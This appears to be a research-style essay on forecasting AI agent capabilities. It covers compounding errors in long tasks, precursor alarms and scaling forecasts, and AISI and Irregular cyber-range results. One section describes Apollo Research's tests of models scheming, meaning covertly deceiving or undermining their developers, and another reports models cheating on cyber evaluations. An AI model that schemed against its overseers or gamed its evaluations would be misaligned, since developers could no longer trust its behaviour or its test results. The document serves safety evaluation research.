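Khanal and colleagues reported that success rates fell faster with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They ran ten openly available models on 396 software, web-research and document-processing tasks, for 23,392 attempts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. Treating a long task as four independent short ones, they expected it to complete 0.758⁴ = 33% of the long tasks, but it completed 22%. They attributed the shortfall to positively correlated errors, because an agent that becomes confused tends to stay confused.

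That explanation fails if the success rate of each step stays the same. For two steps,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + covariance

and the covariance is positive when the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose both steps succeed 80% of the time overall, but a failure at the first reduces the chance at the second to 40%. To keep the second step's overall rate at 80%, its chance after a success must be 90%. Both steps then succeed 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, compared with 64% under independence. The extra mistakes fall on attempts that had already failed. Khanal and colleagues derive a maximum success rate for correlated errors, but their formula gives 62% here, which is below the true value.

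A real shortfall would require harder steps in the longer tasks, failed handovers between steps, or a risk of failure that rises as the work goes on. Some of Khanal and colleagues' results point to harder tasks. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its attempts at short tasks before finishing the first subtask, compared with 25% of its attempts at very long tasks. An agent that fails so early has had little time to accumulate errors.

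Qwen3 30B is also unusual, since eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same fourfold rule predicts. The rule is a rough guess. The long tasks take people 30 to 120 minutes and the short ones at most five, but some document tasks of 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight actions from an agent. If the long tasks were 5.4 times as long as the short ones, Qwen3 30B's 22% would match the prediction.

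*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) used artificial tasks whose steps are all of the same kind, which makes length easier to define. Across nine mostly older models and four kinds of task, the constant-hazard curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

One task departed sharply from that pattern. An agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, looking up each one to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of eight-link chains in 87% of attempts. At a constant hazard, it would have reached the end of sixteen-link chains in about 76% (0.87²), but it did so in only 13%. Each link was as hard to look up as the last, so a rising hazard is the likelier explanation. The evidence is limited, because the scores are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts each, and a smaller Qwen model did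 better with sixteen links than with four.

Mittal also reports that agents got 58% of steps right in the first third of long runs and 44% in the last third, and interprets the drop as a rising hazard. But a hazard rate must be calculated only from runs that have not yet gone wrong, and these averages seem to include steps taken after the first error. An agent with a constant 3% hazard that never recovered from a mistake would get 85% of steps right in the first third of a 30-step task and 46% in the last.

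### Recovery from mistakes

An agent that can notice a mistake and try again need not get every step right the first time. Suppose each try at a step succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the agent notices and tries again with probability d. Its eventual chance of passing the step, r, satisfies r = p + (1 − p)dr, so

r = p / (1 − d(1 − p))

The table applies this to a step that succeeds 90% of the time on the first try.

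| Share of failures noticed and retried | Eventual success at each step | Success at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.989 | 0.80 |

Better recovery from mistakes could by itself make a rare success common. A component test that stops at the first mistake would miss this change because it measures only p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The formula overestimates success in real attacks, though, because it assumes that every retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, when a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

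Models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and by OpenAI's later o1. The GPT-4 agent kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, and o1 did so in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4, perhaps because it was failing on harder tasks. Both newer and older models struggled when they got no feedback from the environment on whether a solution was correct. Recovery should therefore be easier after a command that returns an error than after a wrong assumption about which server holds the data.

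*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced mistakes through 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the mistake before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

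These figures do not give a general recovery rate, because a sample of failures leaves out any team that corrected its mistake and finished the task. Wang, Wen and colleagues also used an AI model, Claude, to identify the mistakes. Their results are more informative about why retries fail. Returning the agent to its state before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. That fits with how repeated attempts on the same task tend to fail together.

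### Measurements that would settle the question

Testing consecutive steps in pairs can expose failed handovers, and it also narrows the limits on the whole chain's success rate. Suppose a chain has five steps, and a model succeeds at each step 70% of the time and at each pair of neighbouring steps 60% of the time. The whole chain cannot succeed more often than any pair, so the upper limit on its success rate falls from 70% to 60%.

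The lower limit rises as well. Steps 1 and 2 both succeed in 60% of attempts, as do steps 2 and 3, and all of these attempts are among the 70% in which step 2 succeeds. All three steps must therefore succeed in at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 50% of attempts. Adding the fourth and fifth steps in the same way lowers this minimum to 40% and then 30%. Four pair tests narrow the possible success rate for the whole chain from 0–70% to 30–60%. If each step depends only on the one before it, the estimate is 0.7 × (0.6/0.7)⁴ = 38%, more than twice the product of the single-step scores.

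Finding out why the steps depend on each other takes a different experiment. Zhao recommends running the same task many times at each of several lengths, with each longer version adding steps without changing the earlier ones. Testers would record where each run first goes wrong and calculate the failure rate at each step from the runs that reached it without an error.

Researchers could also start some runs halfway through a 20-step attack, from a state that a person had prepared, and compare them with runs in which the model reached the same point on the same network by itself. If the prepared runs do better, the model's earlier work is making the later steps harder for it. If both kinds do equally well but fail more often than on the first ten steps, the later steps are harder in themselves. If the model's own runs do better, it has probably learned something useful during the earlier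 steps.

Zhao also suggests inserting known errors to measure how often an agent notices and repairs them. Testers should spread all these runs over many targets. Ten attempts on each of 20 networks would show how much of the apparent dependence comes from some networks being easier than others. Two hundred attempts on one network would measure the success rate there very precisely but could not show this.

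## Whether early-warning tests have given warning

A test of one step can give useful warning even if nobody knows how the steps depend on each other, provided its score rises long enough before the whole ability appears for a developer to act. Staged safeguards, such as the zones that Pistillo and Stix proposed, rely on such early warning. The few researchers who have checked got mixed results. Apollo Research found its own warning tests unreliable, while a signal inside very small models worked well after its designer fixed a serious flaw.

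### What counts as a warning

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe sets out how to score an alarm. Its *lead time* is how long before the ability appears it goes off. An ability that appears without any alarm is a *miss*, and an alarm that goes off afterwards has no lead time. Among cases where the ability never appears, the *false-alarm rate* is the share in which the alarm goes off. Measuring this rate requires such cases, and Howe found that earlier studies of early-warning signals lacked them.

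Testers have to report misses and false alarms together, because they can avoid all misses by flagging every model. Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models will gain a dangerous ability before the next round of testing, and a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. On average, it will produce 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones per 100 models. A developer might accept this to avoid misses, but people may stop responding after several false alarms.

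Some alarms are hard to classify. Google DeepMind (2025) bases its risk assessments on early-warning tests. Reaching an alert threshold is meant to show that a model could reach a critical level before the next tests. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Its more capable successor also reached it but remained below the critical level, according to the passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. These alerts could be false alarms or very early warnings. Howe therefore separates runs where an ability might still appear with more training from runs where it cannot, and uses the second group to certify false-alarm rates.

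### Apollo Research's back-test

Apollo Research tests AI models for *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what developers or users want. In May 2024 it wrote tests for reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know, two skills it thought scheming required. It used them to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets of tests.

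In one self-reasoning task, the model must write an email containing a word that a filter scrambles, so it has to notice the problem and edit the filter's list. In a task about other people's knowledge, it orders supplies for a gender reveal party and must keep the doctor's result hidden from the parent. In the scheming tests, the model receives a goal and can discover that its developers want something else. The tests measure whether it deceives or undermines them. Every task has an easy, a medium and a hard version, and the harder versions include fewer hints. Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each.

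Apollo compared the precursor and scheming scores directly and found that the precursors predicted scheming poorly. The easy versions were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. The precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with a published index of general ability, and the scheming scores had a correlation of 0.412 with it, which was not statistically significant. General ability therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the precursor scores (0.816²) but only a sixth of the variation in scheming (0.412²). If general ability were all that the two sets of tests had in common, their scores would have a correlation of 0.816 × 0.412 = 0.34, and the precursors would account for about 11% of the variation in scheming.

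Apollo also looked for a rule that could warn developers, such as "no model that scores below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". It tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs had few misses, but often only because the rule was so easy to satisfy. For example, with a precursor threshold of 0.32 and a scheming threshold of 0.85, a model could scheme in most of its runs without counting as a miss. Misses were common when the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

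If scheming requires the precursor skills, models should do better on the precursor tests than on the scheming tests. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. The hard precursor tasks often required a single unusual insight. In the email task without hints, a model has to suspect that something is altering its own output, and even very capable models often did not check and scored zero. The test was therefore harder than the skill it was meant to measure, and a model could lack the insight and still be able to scheme.

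The scheming tests were also a problem because they measure inclination as well as ability. If two models each succeeded in 80% of the schemes they attempted, but one attempted a scheme in 5% of runs and the other in 50%, they would score 0.04 and 0.40. No test of ability could predict that difference. This matters less for hacking, where testers can instruct the model to attack. In any field, a precursor test that depends on one odd insight would give poor warning.

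Apollo describes the work as a small research note. The note compared 22 models after the fact, so it shows whether the models that did well on one set also did well on the other, but not how many months of warning a developer would have had. Many of the hard scores were zero on both sets, which left little to compare. Apollo advises testers to measure the dangerous ability directly wherever possible. A direct test removes the doubt about whether the precursor matters, but it gives advance warning only if it can detect rare or partial successes.

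### A warning signal inside small models

Howe looked for a signal inside the model instead of in its test scores. The target capability was *induction*, the ability to recognise that a passage is repeating and continue it as before. In transformer language models, induction depends on a simpler mechanism that links each token to the one before it. Earlier research had shown this, so Howe knew which precursor to watch.

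Howe trained 30 very small transformers on an invented language. They differed only in their random starting values, and they learned to copy between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off for each model when its previous-token mechanism reached a fixed strength. The alarms went off in nearly the same order as the models learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median alarm came 975 steps before the model learned to copy, or about 15% of the training needed.

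An alarm based on the training loss had the same rank correlation, 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the model had learned to copy.

Howe derived a rule from these runs that the model will learn to copy 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. Howe then fixed the rule publicly and tested it on new runs. The rule held in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the training text, and in 9 out of 10 with a different invented language. Its 300-step window is fairly narrow, given that the original 30 models learned to copy over a range of 1,750 steps.

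To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 models that could not learn to copy, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The alarm did not go off for any of them. Howe suspected that this test was too easy and designed a language in which knowing the previous token helped with another task. When trained on that language, all ten models that could not learn to copy formed the mechanism and set off the alarm.

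To remedy this, Howe required a second signal, early signs of copying in the model's output, at the same check as the first. The combined alarm did not go off in any of the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where copying developed, it went off a median of 1,900 steps ahead and ranked the runs perfectly. The output signal was also unreliable by itself, giving a temporary false alarm in two of those ten.

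Tests of component skills for cyberattacks could raise the same kind of false alarm. Developers train models to find software flaws because programmers need that skill, so scores will rise whether or not the model is getting closer to carrying out a complete attack. Howe's result suggests pairing the component test with evidence of progress on the whole task, such as completing several consecutive steps.

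The timing rule also depended on how Howe trained the models. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long, or about 2,200 steps. This was roughly twice the latest time the rule allowed. Across 80 runs, Howe found that the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off, and switched to forecasting a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times that step. The new forecast was correct in all five runs at a new learning rate, though the window is much wider. For an alarm at step 5,000, it runs from step 5,550 to 6,800.

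A change in training can also stop a monitor from giving any warning. In 466 earlier runs, Howe studied networks that memorise their training examples long before they learn the general rule. One monitor, tuned to avoid false alarms, gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning under familiar conditions. It failed when Howe changed the training method, because the change disrupted the features the monitor used to rule out false alarms.

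These results are encouraging but narrow, since they cover one skill with a known precursor, in small models trained by a single author. None of the 33 blocked runs produced a false alarm, but the true rate could still be nearly 9%, by the same calculation that gave the limit for ten failed attacks. Howe also found that the mechanism appeared before the copying skill in seven series of publicly available models from three families, so the order holds beyond the invented languages. But five of the seven learned to copy at the same point in training, so there were no differences in timing among them to predict. Developers of the largest models usually have only one run, and they have no blocked version to compare it with. For most dangerous abilities, nobody yet knows which internal mechanism to watch.

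### Forecasting from general ability

A precursor test is worth running only if it gives better warning than measurements developers already have. The obvious alternative is a measure of the model's general ability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. A single weighted average of these scores explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages together explained about 97%.

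They used these averages to predict success on other tasks. With a single general score S, their curve for the success rate p is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = aS + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each task. This can produce a sudden ability without any chain of steps. If each new model adds 2 to the right-hand side, success can go from 2% to 13%, then 53%, then 89%.

Ruan and colleagues used curves fitted to weaker models to predict the results of stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, they could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to predict where performance would rise sharply. They published their curves in May 2024, and when they checked them against 20 newer models that September, the predictions were accurate. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models. That prediction relied heavily on programming skill,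 so even a forecast from general ability depended partly on a component skill.

Their method needs a model's scores on the standard tests, so it cannot by itself give a date. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) added dates to the forecast. They used a straight line to predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then a curve to predict its score on a particular test from that rating. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. In a back-test on 38 models, the typical error for the leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores from release dates alone.

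A February 2025 paper forecast how well AI agents would do in January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), Cybench (hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where a score of 1 matches human experts). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best results by the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people.

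| Test | Forecast from general ability | Median human forecast | Best result by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 (five of seven tasks) |

The statistical forecast was reasonably close for software but much too low for hacking and research. Its RE-Bench figure assumed little effort to get the best out of each model, which explains some of the error on that test. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they were fitted mostly to models that predated the new reasoning methods. The Cybench result is the most worrying for safety planning, because Cybench was the only test of a dangerous skill, and the predictions from human forecasters and the statistical forecast were both too low.

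The forecasts for agents with a simple, standard setup were further off. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. The following month, the best model scored 76.8% (Willison 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). SWE-bench runs every model in that comparison with the same minimal agent, so the setup is fairly close to the one in the forecast. But many of the models used high reasoning settings, and the forecast had not allowed for the extra computation.

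The forecasts of dates had similar results. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, which was nearly right. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, according to a commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, after Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8% in February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called the new model's results on many tests "a striking leap". For agents with the simple setup, however, the forecast date for 90% was January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists one at 97% by 1 September 2026, so these agents passed 90% at least 16 months earlier than forecast.

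The best guess for when AI would match human experts on RE-Bench was December 2026, about a year too late if the result on five tasks is representative. The true date fell within the 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033, but a range of nearly eight years is too wide for a developer to plan when to have safeguards ready.

General ability is therefore a serious alternative to precursor tests for forecasting ordinary skills, although it is less useful for predicting dates. It would not have made Apollo's forecasts accurate, since it was only weakly related to scheming. It is also a poor guide to when a model will cross a company's risk threshold. Survey respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did so. One event cannot show that the 30% estimate was wrong, but Epoch AI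 found that many respondents had doubted models could give non-experts meaningful help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also notes that real harm is difficult to predict from test results.

### Gaps in the public record

Better back-tests need consistent measurements over several generations of models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for such measurements in public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven systems had both an estimate of the computation used in training and a time horizon from METR, which leaves seven data points for studying how the time horizon rises with computation. Developers had published no usable computation figure for most of the closed systems, and none of the 35 openly available ones had a time horizon.

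Changes to the tests can also look like changes in the models. Seven systems had results on both the old and new versions of METR's task set. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were about 1.2 times as large on the new version. If one model's time horizon was 16 times as long as another's on the old version, it would be about 28 times as long on the new one (16^1.206). With so few systems in common, that 28 could be anywhere from 17 to 47. A forecaster who joined the two sets of results into one trend could mistake the change of test for faster progress, or set off an alarm because of it.

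Nearly three quarters of the 71 measurements in Costa's collection came from METR's programme, so any flaw in METR's tasks or methods would affect all of those measurements at once. Costa selected the systems partly for this analysis, so the percentages do not describe the whole field. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reached the compatible conclusion that too few forecasts of human-level AI have been resolved to show which forecasting methods are reliable.

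Costa wants forecasters to state exactly what they are predicting, which version of a test they used, how it relates to earlier versions, and what tools and computation the model had. They should also disclose how many systems have data on both the predictor and the outcome, and how much their evidence depends on one source. They should set the rules of a back-test before seeing the results.

### How to run a fair test

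Researchers could test precursor alarms on harmless abilities that models have acquired recently, such as setting up complicated software without help. They would run the precursor test and the full task on successive models from several developers, including models that never complete the full task. They would choose the alarm threshold using only the older models, then apply it unchanged to the newer ones. They should test an alarm based on general ability the same way, because a precursor test adds nothing unless it warns earlier or more reliably than that alarm.

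To show with 95% confidence that an early-warning test misses fewer than 10% of new abilities, researchers would need 29 independent cases without a miss. Models from one developer share data and methods, so 29 related models would provide weaker evidence. Including many different abilities would help, although a test that works for software installation may not work for virology.

Cases in which the ability never appears are harder to find, because most abilities that researchers study eventually appear. Developers could create some by training small models without the data that a particular ability needs, while keeping other data that rewards the precursor skill. For example, they could train a model on ordinary debugging but on nothing about breaking into networks. Howe's alarm seemed perfect until it was tested on models of this kind.

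The lead time also has to be long enough for the developer to build safeguards. Suppose a precursor test could trigger an alarm eight months before an ability arrives, but the developer runs it only every three months. The developer could then learn of the alarm with as little as five months left. If the safeguards take six months to build, the warning would come too late, even though the back-test would count it as a success.

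## What simulated cyberattacks show about chains

Testers have already tried the same successive models on both isolated hacking challenges and whole attacks, which provides part of the data that a fair back-test needs. In AISI's isolated challenges, which have four levels of difficulty, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the challenges at that level.

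Researchers can safely test whole attacks on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network. AISI's range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, and the final goal is to take data from a protected internal database. Models can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

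AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports expert-challenge scores for several models, including a slightly lower one for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Expert challenges solved | Average steps completed | Whole attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | no more than 16 | 0 of 10 |
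| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 73% (later 68.6%) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | – | – | 6 of 10 |

The component scores ranked the models in line with their results on the simulated attacks. The two models that solved about 70% of the expert challenges finished the same number of attacks, while GPT-5.4 solved about half and finished none. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics used GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of tests to argue that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic had suggested. The attack results available by then gave this argument some support.

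### From challenge scores to a whole attack

Predicting the actual completion rate is much harder. If each of the 32 steps were as difficult as an average expert challenge, Mythos Preview would finish with probability 0.73³², or about once in 24,000 attempts. If each of the nine milestones were that difficult, it would finish 6% of the time (0.73⁹). It finished three times in ten. Both predictions are too low, and they differ by a factor of about 1,400 only because they divide the same attack into different numbers of parts.

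Most steps are probably easier than an expert challenge. Twenty hours of human work over 32 steps averages less than 40 minutes per step, and many steps may require only ordinary skills. A forecaster would need component tests that match the steps in difficulty as well as subject. Cheating could also distort the scores. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats on a challenge may lack the skill the challenge is supposed to measure.

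### Whether all the steps could be equally hard

The range results allow a test of the product model that does not use the challenge scores. Suppose every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and an attempt ends at its first failure. The chance of completing at least k steps is then pᵏ, so the average number completed is

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

A completion rate of 30% requires p = 0.963, because 0.963³² = 0.30. The formula then gives an average of about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. For Opus 4.6, an average of 16 steps requires p = 0.953 and implies a completion rate of about 22%. At that rate, the chance of no completions in ten attempts is about 9%.

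Neither result is enough to reject the model. With p = 0.963, individual attempts vary so much that an average over ten would typically be off by 3.7 steps, about the size of the gap for Mythos Preview. A coincidence with a 9% chance of happening is also not very rare.

The failed attempts are more informative. In a chain of equally hard steps, more attempts fail at early steps than at late ones, because fewer attempts reach the late ones. Failed attempts should therefore complete fewer than 15.5 steps on average, however good the model is. Opus 4.6's ten failures averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three successes, so its seven failures averaged nearly 18. The 17 failures together averaged 16.7 steps. If the steps were equally hard, the step rates calculated above would give an average of about 12, with a standard error of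 about 2.

So attempts tended to fail later than they would in an equal-step chain. One explanation is a *bottleneck*, a step much harder than the rest. The next table shows what would happen if step 21 were the bottleneck and the other 31 steps were equally easy.

| Model | Success at each ordinary step | Success at step 21 | Average steps completed | Whole attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
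| Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 16.4 | 1% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.99 | 0.41 | 21.8 | 30% |

These invented rates closely reproduce the observed results, but that is weak evidence for them, because a chain with one bottleneck has three adjustable numbers and the equal-step model has only one. Several moderately hard steps near the end would also fit. If there were such a bottleneck, a forecast would depend on which skills were tested. Tests of the ordinary skills would have shown almost no difference between the two AI models, while a test of the skill needed at step 21 would have shown a twentyfold improvement.

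### Token limits and small samples

The token limit may also explain the late failures. An attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure even if the model could have completed every remaining step. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected it to do better with more.

Suppose a model can complete every step, but the number of tokens it uses per step follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 million. It would finish all 32 steps within the limit about 10% of the time. If its successor used an average of only 3 million tokens per step, it would finish about 61% of the time. This modest gain in efficiency would look as if a new ability had suddenly appeared, although both models had every skill. Component tests with generous limits would miss the change unless testers also recorded how many tokens each task used.

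The choice of limit can also distort a trend. AISI reports that raising the limits changes how capable models appear, how hard a task they can solve, and how fast the field seems to advance.

With only ten attempts, chance can also affect the results substantially. Three completions in ten give a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for the true completion rate. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally good, all three completions would still have come from Mythos Preview about 11% of the time. The increase from three completions to six between versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the difference between none for Opus 4.6 and six for the later Mythos Preview, since chance alone would produce it about once in 200 comparisons.

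If every step were equally likely to succeed, completion rates of 7% and 65% would correspond to per-step success rates of 92% and 99%, so component scores would have to be very precise to narrow the forecast.

### A shorter chain that proved harder

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a chain of seven steps. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, although it sometimes completed the 32 steps of The Last Ones.

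The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before the industrial systems, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking them. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same part of the range. The end-to-end score of zero was therefore almost no evidence about skill at attacking industrial systems, which was what set this range apart. To measure that skill, testers would have had to start the model past the point where it got stuck.

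AISI reported that the later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Its 60% completion rate on The Last Ones corresponds to a 98.4% success rate per step. At that rate, it would complete Cooling Tower's seven steps 89% of the time, far above the observed 30%. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of a chain's difficulty, and a per-step success rate from one range cannot be applied to another.

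### A trend in single skills that ran too slow

AISI also tracks models' 80% time horizons (the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time) on its isolated tests, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

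Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single unusual model had produced it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Even forecasters who agreed fairly closely on the past trend could have been surprised by the next models.

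The revision greatly changed the forecast for long chains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching 20 hours, the human time for The Last Ones, would take 6.2 more doublings, which means late 2029 at the November rate and early 2028 at the February rate. Mythos Preview completed the 20-hour attack in April 2026. This comparison overstates the trend's error, because three successes in ten attempts is well short of 80% and attempts on the range could use 40 times as many tokens. Even so, a government that used the trend to judge when whole attacks would become possible would have been badly misled.

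By then the isolated tests were also becoming too easy to measure further progress. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Even perfect scores leave the success rate of a long chain uncertain. A model that passes 30 attempts in a row could still have a true success rate as low as 90.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Under the product model, a 32-step chain could then succeed anywhere from 4% to 100% of the time. Component tests therefore become least useful for the product model just as the whole attack becomes feasible, unless testers add harder tasks or run the existing ones many more times.

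### Small gains in skills and large gains in attacks

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the clearest comparison between two successive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI systems, worked with OpenAI on the comparison. It used short tasks for single skills, multi-stage operations that a model had to plan and carry out, and FrontierCyber, a set of tasks on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses.

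| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single skills: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single skills: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage operations | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The single skills improved a little or not at all, while success at whole operations more than doubled. The product model can account for that. Suppose a typical operation needs four steps like the flaw-finding tasks, two like the network tasks and one like the evasion tasks. The predicted success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is

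0.85⁴ × 0.94² × 0.51 = 0.24

and for GPT-6 Astra it is 1 × 1 × 0.52 = 0.52. Both are close to the measured 27% and 59%. The mix of steps is invented, however, and many other mixes would fit badly. A real test would require someone to list the steps in each operation before seeing the results.

The scores also conflict with the assumption that every operation requires evasion as hard as Irregular's evasion tasks. If that were true, GPT-6 Astra could succeed at most 52% of the time, because a chain cannot succeed more often than its weakest step, but it succeeded 59% of the time. With only ten operations, the difference could be noise. It is also possible that some operations require little evasion or that the separate evasion tasks are unusually hard. In either case, a forecaster who treated evasion as an essential step would have set the ceiling too low.

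Better planning may also explain the improvement. Irregular designed the multi-stage operations to test planning, adapting and recovering from failures, which none of the three single-skill scores measures directly. A large gain in recovering from failures could have doubled the success rate even if the other skills had stayed the same.

Chained forecasts often rely on people's predictions of difficulty to match component tests to steps. On FrontierCyber, such predictions set apart the hardest challenges but were otherwise a poor guide to what models could solve. Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, called Elite.

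### Zero Energy

AISI built a much harder range, Zero Energy, after models began to complete The Last Ones. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it took five months to design and build. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) says that SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The models were told to gain administrator control over the research part of the network, and they received no hints.

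Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and that an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

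Twelve successes in a row imply a true success rate above 78% at 95% confidence, so this jump is far less likely to be luck than the differences on The Last Ones. A long chain could produce such a jump. If an attack has 32 steps with equal success rates, raising the rate at each step from 93% to 99.7% raises the success rate for the whole attack from 10% to 90%.

A new skill could produce it as well. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. If the attack depended on such research, a forecast based on the skills that earlier ranges required would have left it out.

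The range's design makes it hard to choose between these explanations. AISI had planted a route through its earlier ranges, so it knew the steps in advance and could count how many a model completed. It planted no route in Zero Energy. This makes the test more realistic, but it also means that nobody had a list of steps beforehand and could multiply their success rates. SaferAI's cyber risk models, for example, need such a list.

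A network may also have several routes in. If a model tries ten routes, each with an independent 5% chance of success, it gets in 40% of the time. If the chance on each route rises to 20%, it gets in 89% of the time, but a tester who had found only one of the ten would have expected 20%.

#### The missing first step

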